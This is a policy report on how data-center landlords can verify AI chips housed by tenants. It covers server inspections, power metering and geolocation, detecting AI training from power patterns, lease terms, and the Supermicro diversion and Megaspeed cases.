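Reading the serial numbers links the server cases to particular sales. If the landlord shares the numbers with the manufacturer, the manufacturer can also identify servers it sold to someone else, which might reveal smuggled machines. But a label can be on the wrong machine, and it does not prove that the machine works. A running server can report its own serial number and those of its chips through its management software. This report is harder to fake than a label, but the tenant has to log in to produce it.

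Finally, the tenant runs all the servers under heavy load for an hour while the landlord watches the meters. The hall should draw between about 0.8 and 1.3 megawatts, depending on how close the servers come to their rated power. This test would expose empty cases but not an electric heater drawing the same power, so the landlord also needs the servers' own reports of which chips they contain.

The landlord can do the slower checks on a sample. If *d* of the *N* servers are fake and it tests *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is:

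**1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)**

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 25 fakes among the 125 servers, testing 10 finds at least one about 90 percent of the time. With five fakes, the chance falls to about 35 percent. Sampling is therefore likely to catch large-scale substitution but will often miss the replacement of a few servers. It also works only if the inspector picks the servers on the day of the test, since a tenant that picks them can avoid the fakes.

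A data center in Shenzhen full of smuggled H100s could pass every test of whether the chips are present and working. The legality of their export depends on the license, the buyer and the shipping route, so the landlord would need sales and shipping documents from outside the building to check it.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors alleged a scheme to divert AI servers to China that depended on inspectors accepting what they could see. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, which names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The department does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns people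 associated with it, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company they call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

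To hide this, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to keep the real servers. The manufacturer audited one rented warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors say some of the same replicas were later set out at a rented warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December 2025.

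Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Sun's plea does not prove the charges against Liaw and Chang, which remain allegations. Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in August that its board's investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, but Gerut notes that the company gave few details.

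If the allegations are true, an inspector who only looked at the replicas could not have established whether they were the servers Company-1 had bought, whether they worked, or where the real ones had gone. The U.S. Department of Justice describes an attempt to pass the Commerce inspection but does not say whether it succeeded. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors say that during one audit, a company auditor who should have been on site was elsewhere, being entertained at the buyer's expense.

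Reviewing paperwork had not worked either. In 2024, an earlier internal investigation at Supermicro examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had diverted products. Gerut points out that the alleged smuggling was already under way, according to the dates in the court records.

The most useful evidence in the government's account may be the surveillance video, which, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, shows Sun and another broker preparing the replicas before the Commerce inspection. The department does not say who owned the cameras. An inspector sees a building for a few hours, while a landlord's cameras also record the night before, but the footage helps only if someone has a reason to watch it.

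### Would a meter have exposed the replicas?

A landlord's electricity meter probably would not have exposed the replicas at the warehouse, even though they could not run. Real servers in storage draw no power either, so an honest buyer would have produced the same reading of zero.

The power meter would have been much more useful if Company-1 had claimed that the servers were running in a data hall. Two thousand eight-chip H100 servers draw about 20 megawatts at rated power, and a noticeable amount even when idle. A hall full of replicas would have drawn almost nothing, which the landlord could have seen on the first day without opening any cases.

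A landlord's lease records might have helped even though the servers were supposedly in storage. As its purchases grew, Company-1 had to show that it had somewhere to put the servers. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false leases to make it appear that the company had enough data-center capacity, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. A seller can check a lease by independently asking the landlord whether the buyer is a tenant and how many kilowatts it has reserved. A dishonest landlord could lie, and a forger could invent a landlord, but a real, honest landlord could reveal in one email that the buyer was not a tenant.

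Storage also becomes a less plausible explanation over time. A buyer may well need a warehouse for a few weeks while builders finish its data hall. If expensive chips are still in boxes after several months, the seller could reasonably refuse further orders until it sees them running. Alternatively, an inspector could have a few randomly chosen boxed servers switched on, at the warehouse or somewhere with suitable power. Testing one server would be enough to expose the deception if every server in the room were a replica.

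### Manufacturer visits and location software

A manufacturer can inspect a site, as Nvidia has tried to do with Megaspeed. It has better information than the landlord because it knows which serial numbers it shipped, and its engineers can open a server and recognise a fake. But it sees the site only on the day of the visit, often guided by the buyer, and it wants to keep selling to that buyer. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the compliance team put shipments on hold and ordered audits, but Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. A landlord is on site every day and earns nothing from the sale of the chips, though it does earn rent from housing them.

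Software can check a chip's location without anyone visiting. One method times how long the chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

**maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds**

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds, and a smuggler cannot make the answer arrive sooner. The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key built into the hardware, because otherwise a nearby computer could answer for it. The 300-kilometre circle includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the test can rule out China but cannot identify the building.

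Some American lawmakers want to require location tracking in advanced chips, but industry leaders doubt that it would stop the illicit trade, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Tracking works only while a chip is switched on and connected, so neither it nor a power meter can detect stored chips.

| Situation | Landlord of the declared hall | Manufacturer's visit | Location software |
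|---|---|---|---|
| Real servers running in the hall | Racks and power draw match the claim | Serial numbers match and samples work | Places each chip in a region |
| Real servers stored elsewhere | No delivery | Serial numbers match and samples work | No signal |
| Replicas stored elsewhere | No delivery | Samples fail, if anyone tests them | No signal |
| Servers removed after an inspection | Departure record and a fall in power, if the landlord controls the exit and meters the hall | Nothing until the next visit | Signal stops, and may return from a new place |

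The landlord's main advantage over the manufacturer is therefore that it can notice servers leaving. A seller could require the buyer to house the servers with a landlord that will report any large removal. The buyer would have to agree to the reporting in its lease, and the landlord would need control of the loading dock. A retail landlord normally has that control, but a wholesale landlord may have given it to the tenant.

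## Why landlords cannot see workloads or remote users

A landlord can count 1,000 H100s in a tenant's hall and still not know who is using them, or whether they are training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Its staff have physical access to the servers but cannot log on to them. Power readings give some hints about the type of work. Researchers published several promising experiments with them in 2026, but in nearly all of these they took measurements somewhere a landlord cannot reach.

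### Where the landlord's view stops

Suppose the tenant is a neocloud. A remote user opens an account with it and logs on over the internet. The tenant's scheduler, a program that divides the chips among waiting jobs, assigns the user some servers. The user's code runs on them, and the tenant records the hours and bills the user. All of this happens in software that the tenant runs, so the landlord has no record of it.

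Equinix's *Privacy Statement* (2025) says the company does not access or process "in any manner" the data on customers' own equipment in its buildings. Its *Shared Responsibility Model* makes colocation customers responsible for most of the computing equipment and software, for the data that passes through it, and for protecting that data with measures such as encryption. Equinix could physically do more than these documents describe. A technician with a key to the cage could presumably tap a network cable or pull out a drive, but the data would usually be encrypted, and the tenant would hold the encryption keys.

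A colocation operator can see more when it sells a different product. Equinix, for example, also offers a managed private cloud, which is a form of IaaS. The same operator can therefore be a landlord to one customer and a cloud provider to another, so a regulator has to ask which service each customer is buying.

A cloud provider has many of the records a landlord lacks. The table compares the two, using an inventory of cloud providers' records that Heim and colleagues compiled from conversations with providers, public data and privacy policies. The landlord's column assumes ordinary colocation with no extra services.

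| Record | Cloud provider | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Name and payment details | Each customer that rents chips | The tenant only |
| Internet addresses and login times | Each customer's account | Only people who use the landlord's own customer portal |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Each customer, from billing | None; a rough estimate for the whole tenant from power |
| Power use | Often each server | The rack or the hall |
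| Traffic between servers | Yes | No |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers | No |
| Code and data | Not normally | No |

The most important information a landlord lacks is a record of how many chips each cloud customer uses and for how many hours. The cloud provider counts the hours it bills, so even a customer that gives a false name would find it hard to falsify them.

Portal records are a small exception. Equinix collects the internet addresses and associated locations of people who use its customer portals, where a tenant's staff manage their services. These records could show an investigator that someone in an unexpected country manages the tenant's account. But they don't cover the people who log on to the tenant's chips, because those people never use the landlord's portal.

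### What network services reveal

Many landlords also sell network connections, and they learn something from each kind. The simplest is a cross-connect, a cable that the landlord runs from one tenant's cage to another tenant or to a telecoms carrier. The order for the cable names both ends. If a neocloud has a cable to an AI developer's cage, the developer is probably the neocloud's customer, and the landlord may have no other evidence of that relationship. But the landlord does not meter the cable, so it knows nothing about how the two firms use it.

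A tenant may instead rent a port on a switch that the landlord operates. The landlord then knows the port's capacity and can count the data passing through it. If the landlord also provides internet access, its routers handle the address on every packet. This is the closest a landlord gets to seeing remote users, but an address may lead only to a company's gateway or to a virtual private network (VPN), a service that forwards its users' traffic under its own address. Encryption hides the content of the traffic. If the tenant buys internet access from an outside carrier, the landlord does not see even the addresses.

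Low network traffic does little to help a landlord distinguish training a model from serving a chatbot, because neither needs much outside bandwidth. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the outside world while it is under way, so a hall that draws 1 megawatt but has almost no traffic might be training a model. It might also be serving a chatbot, since a million words of text a second comes to roughly 50 megabits per second before overheads, or half a percent of the capacity of a 10-gigabit port. Low traffic does make it less likely that the tenant is serving video.

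A busy link between two of the tenant's halls is more informative. Servers that train one model together must keep exchanging results, so heavy traffic between two halls that are both drawing full power suggests the tenant is running them as one cluster. This could matter under the American remote-access rule, which can count linked data centers together. A large backup would also fill the link, but it should end within hours or days.

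### Why training makes power rise and fall

Large AI models usually train on many chips working in lockstep. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a 2025 paper by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the cycle. Each chip uses its own share of the training data to calculate how the model should change. The chips then combine their results, and none can start the next round until all have finished. They draw nearly their maximum power while calculating and can fall close to idle while exchanging results.

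One chip doing this would barely affect a building's load, but when thousands do it at once, the swings add up and become visible at the rack, across the data center and even on the grid. In readings from a large training job on H100 racks, Choukse and colleagues found most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. The load can also dip for longer when the system pauses to save a copy of the model.

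A hall that serves many users has no common rhythm in its power draw, because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work. Each request draws a short burst of power while the system reads the prompt, then less while it generates the answer. Modern serving software also adds and removes requests at every step (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*), so a single server's power draw does not rise and fall in a regular pattern. Across the hall, these fluctuations largely cancel out, because one server's draw rises while another's falls.

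Kimpson and colleagues use a figure of about 30 percent for the fall in power while the chips synchronise. If the hall with 1,000 H100s in 125 servers draws 1 megawatt when calculating, its power drops to about 700 kilowatts and recovers roughly once a second. That is a swing of 300 kilowatts, or 2.4 kilowatts per server. If the same servers fluctuated by 2.4 kilowatts independently of one another, their combined fluctuation would be only about 27 kilowatts, because it would grow with the square root of their number.

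Most electricity records are far too infrequent to show this. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, calculation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, so a half-hourly record of the training hall would show a steady load of about 900 kilowatts. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities compare planned with actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, which are also hundreds of times too long.

Infrequent power readings still give a weaker clue about the workload. Training looks like a fairly constant industrial load from hour to hour, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), while the load from serving users varies with their requests. A hall that draws the same power day and night for two months is more likely to be training a model than running a popular chatbot. It could also be mining cryptocurrency or using a trained model to process a long queue of documents.

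A landlord can learn even less from a single figure on a monthly bill. *Minos* (2026), a study of power use on computing clusters, compared two programs on the same type of AMD chip. A language model answering prompts produced power spikes throughout its run, while a scientific program stayed near idle most of the time and had a few very high spikes. *Minos* concludes that no single average, median or peak figure is enough to characterise a program.

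### Experiments on inferring work from power

In four experiments from 2026, researchers tried to recognise AI training from power or related signals. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) each measured the current flowing into a single chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from inside the chips. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter on a whole facility.

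| Experiment | Where it measured | Readings per second | What it told apart | Result | Can a landlord use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one Nvidia H200 | 10 million | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy | Only with a probe inside the tenant's server |
| Kimpson | Power cables of one Nvidia H200 | 200,000 | Declared work and anything else | Flagged at least 99.9% of training periods | Only with a probe and trustworthy recordings |
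| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters inside the chip, on nine GPU models | 1 | Training and everything else | 98.2% accuracy | Only with access to the tenant's software |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | 20, though 2 were enough | Training and inference | Found at least 96% of training, with 1% false alarms | Possibly, with a fast enough meter |

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and tested their classifier on models that were not in its training data. Training was identifiable mainly by a short dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, which is still about 39,000 readings a second. Power supplies and distribution equipment smooth out changes this fast before they reach a landlord's meter, so the 97 percent figure has little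 bearing on what a landlord can find out.

Kimpson's method does not require examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what its chip does, an inspector records the chip's current during that work, and software later flags any current that differs from the recording. In 8.8 hours of declared work, the system raised one false alarm. Its weakness is that it depends on a complete and honest initial recording from the operator's own hardware. A landlord could similarly compare a hall's load with its own history, and ask questions if an irregular load suddenly became rhythmic. But Kimpson tested only one chip running one small model, so the method's accuracy on a hall of mixed work is unknown.

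The third experiment would suit landlords better because it needs only one reading a second, but power is just one of the nine measurements that Rahman and Tajdari use. The others, including memory use, temperature and clock speed, all come from Nvidia's monitoring software on the server. A cloud provider that controls the underlying machine can collect them from its customers' jobs. In colocation, the tenant controls the machine and could turn off the monitoring or alter the data, so Rahman and Tajdari say that colocated chips would need tamper-resistant hardware. Their method's accuracy also fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads.

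Only the simulated facility meter resembles what a landlord has. Kimpson and colleagues generated five-minute power records for a site with one large job and several smaller ones, and searched each record for a rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Real training speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so their software tracks changes in the rhythm. It found nearly all the simulated training runs when the operator did not try to hide them.

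The result depends heavily on the meter. At two readings a second the method still worked, but at one reading a second it found only a third of the runs. It failed about as badly when the meter averaged its readings over a full second. A regular swing partly cancels itself out when a meter averages over it:

**share of the swing that remains = |sin(πfT) ÷ (πfT)|**

Here *f* is the number of cycles per second and *T* is the averaging time in seconds. At one cycle per second, averaging over half a second leaves 64 percent of the swing, and averaging over one second leaves nothing. Averaging over 15 minutes leaves less than 0.04 percent, so the 300-kilowatt swing in the example would shrink to about 0.1 kilowatts at most. A landlord whose system stores one reading a minute would need to change its settings or install faster meters to detect the swing.

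Landlords do have some advantages. The separate meter on a wholesale hall shows one firm's load without the rest of the building. Training's power rhythm may also be detectable in a mixed load. Kimpson and colleagues still detected training when the main job accounted for only a fifth of the simulated AI load, but their simulation left out the databases and web servers that other tenants would run in a real retail room.

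False alarms are a more serious problem. At a rate of 1 percent per five-minute period, an honest tenant would trigger about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Combining the evidence from a whole day prevents most of these. With a test that does this, Kimpson and colleagues had three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days that had no large training run. But the test relies on the real site behaving like the simulated one. If a tenant's regular way of working caused a false alarm, it would probably recur every day.

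Several ordinary activities have a regular cycle. Servers processing a long queue of documents in batches can repeat the same steps at the same pace, as can some scientific programs and even the chips' own power controls. The software detects a rhythm, but a person still has to find the cause. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that a 5 percent error rate in classifying workloads might be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator.

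The evidence for the power swings is better than the evidence for the detection rate. Choukse and colleagues had production data, and Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also reports that training causes repeated fluctuations across a facility while inference does not cause similar ones. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility with many chips, and they did not check their own model of inference against measured power. Their 96 percent detection rate justifies trying the method in a real data hall, but not legally requiring landlords to use it.

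A tenant that wants to hide its training can also weaken the rhythm, though this usually makes the training less efficient. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried roughly doubled the computing needed in a small training test, and a full day of simulated monitoring still detected 87 percent of the disguised runs.

### Power smoothing

Data-center firms already have a reason other than evasion to remove the rhythm. A large cluster's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts, and if the swings match a natural frequency of the grid or of a power station's turbines, they can damage equipment. Utilities may therefore limit how quickly and how regularly a customer's load can change. Choukse and colleagues describe three ways to comply: software can give the chips extra work during the pauses, the chips can limit how fast their power changes, or energy storage in the racks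 can absorb the difference.

Nvidia has already added controls to its GB200 chips that slow changes in power and keep power from falling too low. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that the company's cloud business adopted a software method because it could deploy it quickly on the machines it already had. Oracle also says that the smoothing hardware in some newer Nvidia racks lasts only one to two years, so halls with the same chips may have quite different power patterns.

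Smoothing the power load weakens the signal a landlord would use to recognise training. Kimpson and colleagues did not model energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they acknowledge that such storage would erase the signal from an outside meter's readings. An inspector could recover the signal by measuring between the storage and the chips, but if the storage is inside the tenant's racks, the inspector would have to measure inside the tenant's equipment.

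A flat load is therefore poor evidence that a tenant is hiding something. The landlord may have asked for it, since large swings also strain the building's power equipment. If smoothing keeps the chips from falling far below their maximum power, the hall's average load is closer to its rated load, and the landlord can better estimate how many chips are running. But the landlord would know less about what the chips are doing.

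### What perfect classification would leave out

Even a power meter that could always distinguish training from inference would not show a landlord whose model the tenant was training. A Malaysian university and a Chinese technology company could rent the same servers from the same neocloud, train models of the same size and produce the same power pattern, but only the Chinese company would count towards the limit in the American remote-access rule.

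The model's purpose would be just as hard to determine. A model that helps chemists find medicines and one that helps them find poisons could run on identical hardware at the same pace, differing only in their training data and instructions. The problem is worse when several customers share a hall, because the meter records their combined load and the landlord cannot attribute any part of it to a particular customer.

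Size is the only property of a workload that a landlord can judge with some confidence, and it can do so without classifying the work. A 2023 U.S. executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. The same run would take 1,000 H100s nearly 15 years. A landlord whose tenant has 1,000 chips can therefore rule out such a run taking place entirely in its hall, although the hall could still be a small part of a run spread over many sites.

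### The hard drives in Malaysia

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). They planned to build AI models with advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models back to China, which required no smuggling because the chips were already in Malaysia and stayed there.

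A landlord could have noticed parts of this. If the engineers entered its building, it would have their names, photographs and entry times, and perhaps the employer they gave. Guards who searched their bags might have seen the drives. The landlord would also have seen the hall's power use rise when the work began and, with a fast enough meter, perhaps the regular swings in power that training produces.

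None of this is unusual in a data center, where engineers routinely carry drives in and out to replace broken ones or to move data that would take too long to send. A petabyte, for example, takes more than nine days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection running at full speed. Because the data was carried by hand, a landlord measuring network traffic would have missed its arrival. If the engineers' company was renting servers from a tenant, the engineers could have handed the drives to the tenant's staff without entering the building.

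The landlord could not have known what was on the drives, whether the chips were training on that data, or which company would own the resulting model. It would have been even less likely to notice someone transferring the model out of the data center. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. That fits on a drive the size of a phone, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send it in under three minutes.

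Malaysia's trade ministry responded on 18 June 2025 that it was still checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken a domestic law or regulation. It said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions, but also that circumventing export controls was illegal. The American rule on remote access was more than a year away. So even a landlord that had observed every step, from the drives arriving to the model leaving, might have had no clear violation to report.

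## How a landlord can refuse, question or remove a tenant

A landlord that cannot see what its tenant's chips are doing can still turn the tenant away, ask it questions and eventually make it leave. Most of these powers come from the lease. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, advice that the law firm published in December 2025, lists terms that landlords might demand from tenants with AI chips. It is a good guide to what a lease could contain, but signed leases may contain much less. Greenberg Traurig notes that companies that only housed their tenants' servers may have assumed that American export controls were not a serious concern for them. Leases signed under that assumption probably contain little about chips, and a landlord usually can't add terms to an existing lease without the tenant's consent.

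### Before the tenant moves in

A landlord has the most power before it signs a contract, when it can generally turn down an applicant for any lawful business reason without proving wrongdoing. The clearest reason is that the applicant is on the Entity List, a U.S. Commerce Department blacklist of companies that need a license to buy AI chips and other advanced American technology. An applicant that will not name its owners, or that looks far too small for the space it wants, also warrants closer scrutiny.

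The main obstacle to refusing a tenant is the lost revenue. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese technology companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have driven much of the data-center boom in Southeast Asia. A landlord there that refused every applicant with Chinese customers might therefore struggle to fill its halls. A refused applicant can also try another landlord.

Greenberg Traurig advises landlords to trace a tenant's ownership to the ultimate parent and beneficial owners, because some American blacklists extend to companies that a listed firm half owns. Public registers can help. Corporate records show that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, shares a director, a company secretary and a registered address with another Malaysian firm, MSFusion, according to Daily Sabah's *What to know about Megaspeed, blacklisted tech firm with opaque ties*. A shared director is a good reason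 to ask more questions but does not establish common ownership, and MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed. By 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was a Cayman Islands holding company, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, and a landlord's own search would probably stop there.

Landlords already check whether a tenant can pay, and these checks may reveal more than a questionnaire about exports. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Later, 68.4 megawatts were earmarked for Megaspeed at its largest site. At $130 per kilowatt per month, the low end of 2024 American wholesale rents, that capacity would cost about $8.9 million a month. Malaysian rents may be lower, and Megaspeed may have raised money before it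 took the space, but a careful landlord would have asked where the rent money was coming from.

An honest answer from Megaspeed would probably have led the landlord to Alibaba. The Chinese group lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remains its largest customer, according to Financial Times reporting cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. A credit check can therefore identify a remote user that meters and cameras would miss. But finding Alibaba would not have obliged the landlord to refuse Megaspeed, because American rules at the time let Chinese companies rent AI chips outside China.

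Once the landlord knows which chips are coming, it can ask for their export papers. Greenberg Traurig suggests getting the chips' export classification, details of the license or license exception, certificates from the exporter and any intermediaries, and the exporter's electronic filing with the U.S. government. An honest tenant may not have all of these, because it may be several sales away from the exporter. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through distributors, server makers and other partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The landlord can check that the papers agree with one another and with the delivery, but it needs the exporter or BIS to confirm that a license is real.

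### Promises, subletting and inspection

Greenberg Traurig recommends that tenants give a warranty, or contractual promise, that they comply with American law, including the rules on GPUs, and that they indemnify the landlord, or cover its losses, if the promise is false. It also recommends that tenants regularly certify that they are not using the site for military or surveillance AI, and provide evidence of their compliance measures.

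The landlord usually has no way to check such a certificate, and if it is false, will probably find out from a regulator or a newspaper. A neocloud can also take on a new customer the day after it certifies. The certificate is still worth having, because the landlord then has to establish only that the tenant lied to it, which is simpler than establishing that the tenant broke export law. The indemnity is less reliable, because a tenant that has just lost its chips and customers may be unable to pay.

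A lease commonly requires the landlord's consent before another company occupies the space. This should catch a sister company that moves its servers into the tenant's cage, but remote users occupy no space, so a neocloud can rent out every chip it owns without subletting. To cover them, the lease would have to restrict who may use the equipment, for example by requiring the tenant to name any customer with more than a certain number of chips. Neoclouds would resist this, particularly where the landlord also sells cloud services and could approach those customers itself.

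Greenberg Traurig also recommends audit rights, which let a landlord count a tenant's servers, although the tenant still has to log on to show that the chips inside are real. Without audit rights, the landlord may be able to enter the tenant's space only for maintenance and emergencies, and would have a weak legal case for opening cabinets to read serial numbers.

Unexpectedly low power use is a good reason to audit a tenant. In late 2024, BIS inspectors at Megaspeed's Malaysian site reportedly found that Nvidia servers that were supposed to be running were still in sealed shipping crates (Tom's Hardware, *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*). Delays in installing cabling or cooling could explain this, but a landlord with a meter and an audit right could have asked about the low power use in the first month.

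### Cutting the power and ending the lease

Colocation contracts commonly let the landlord suspend service when a tenant doesn't pay or endangers the building. A suspected export violation fits neither ground. If each chip rents for $2 an hour (an assumed price), 1,000 H100s earn their owner $48,000 a day, while the landlord collects about $5,600 a day in rent (1.3 megawatts at $130 per kilowatt per month). A landlord that wrongly cut the power for a week could face a claim for two months' rent. It will therefore want a government order first. The landlord of a powered shell may not control the electricity supply at all.

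Termination also costs the landlord income. Greenberg Traurig recommends that the lease let the landlord terminate if the tenant breaks American law, and preferably that it make the rent for the remaining years due at once. With ten years left, the 1,000-chip tenant would owe about $20 million. Such a clause would remove most of the landlord's financial reason to keep the tenant, if the tenant can pay and a court will enforce the clause.

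A right to terminate for a breach of law is hard to use while the facts are in dispute, because an investigation is not a breach and a criminal case can take years. A lease could instead let the landlord terminate when a government puts the tenant on a named blacklist, or when the tenant fails to answer specified questions by a deadline. The landlord can verify both itself. Greenberg Traurig also suggests terms that let the parties change the lease when the law changes, which would have been useful in November 2026.

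### Megaspeed and Bridge Data Centres

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within three years. Thairath, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show Megaspeed imported about 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, gives the same $4.6 billion total, but its account also relies on press reports, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

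Bloomberg could not account for all these imports in the data centers it identified. Megaspeed's largest site by far belonged to Bridge Data Centres, a landlord owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital. The 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed there could run at most about 54,000 H100s or 37,000 Blackwell chips at rated power, so if the customs count is right, most of the chips were elsewhere. They may have been in crates or in halls the reporters did not know about.

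Nvidia said it had inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times and that all the chips were there. It also said Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China. Megaspeed was Nvidia's customer, so this was not a neutral check. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence that Megaspeed had sent chips to China illegally.

The U.S. Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a November 2026 joint statement with the Justice Department, described in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an on-site check with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced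 no charges against Megaspeed.

The "no sell" listing may not have stopped the deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that large shipments of Nvidia chips kept reaching Megaspeed's Malaysian unit for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission.

Singapore's police are separately investigating possible breaches of local law. UA.News, citing Deutsche Welle, said both investigations were ongoing in November 2026. Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

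Bridge acted long before any of this was settled. In a February 2026 letter, it told the lenders of a $2.8 billion loan that Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud firm, had replaced Megaspeed in all 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer*. Bridge gave no reason in the letter. Bain, Bridge and Zenlayer declined to comment, and Megaspeed did not respond. The account of the letter comes from unnamed people who described it to Bloomberg. Other outlets that carried the story credit Bloomberg, so they are not independent confirmation.

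Nine months after losing its largest site, Megaspeed still had 18 megawatts at DayOne through Speedmatrix. According to Hindustan Times, DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, immediately after the United States put Megaspeed and its units on the Entity List, and said it would end its relationship with Megaspeed within 90 days. Bridge, by contrast, had removed its tenant with no public legal trigger.

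Malaysia has since tried to make its landlords act together. On 24 November its trade ministry said a government agency would advise every data-center operator in the country not to "host, lease space to, (or) provide services to" seven listed companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. A shared list prevents a blacklisted tenant from moving to another operator, unless it changes its name, but it doesn't stop a company that owns its data center. MSFusion, one of the seven, has already bought land for a data center in Johor state, according to the seller.

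The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center belonging to YTL Power, the third landlord in the affair. YTL called reports that its sites had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said that it lawfully supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity, according to The Business Times. Both accounts could be true, because Alibaba could have used the chips from abroad.

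### Pressure from lenders

Banks have unusual influence over data-center landlords because the landlords borrow so much and often use their tenants' contracts as security. Data-center companies based in Asia-Pacific have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. If an important tenant cannot legally operate, it may stop paying rent, and the landlord may then be unable to repay the bank.

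The timing of Bridge's letter fits this kind of pressure well. Bridge began approaching banks for more money around the time it sent the letter, and by March it was seeking $6 billion for Thailand and at least $5 billion for Malaysia. JPMorgan and Citigroup had each committed $120.28 million to Bridge's $2.8 billion loan, and at least nine bankers at global lenders had privately worried about deals that gave Chinese users remote access to American chips, according to The Business Times' *Asia bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips, China*.

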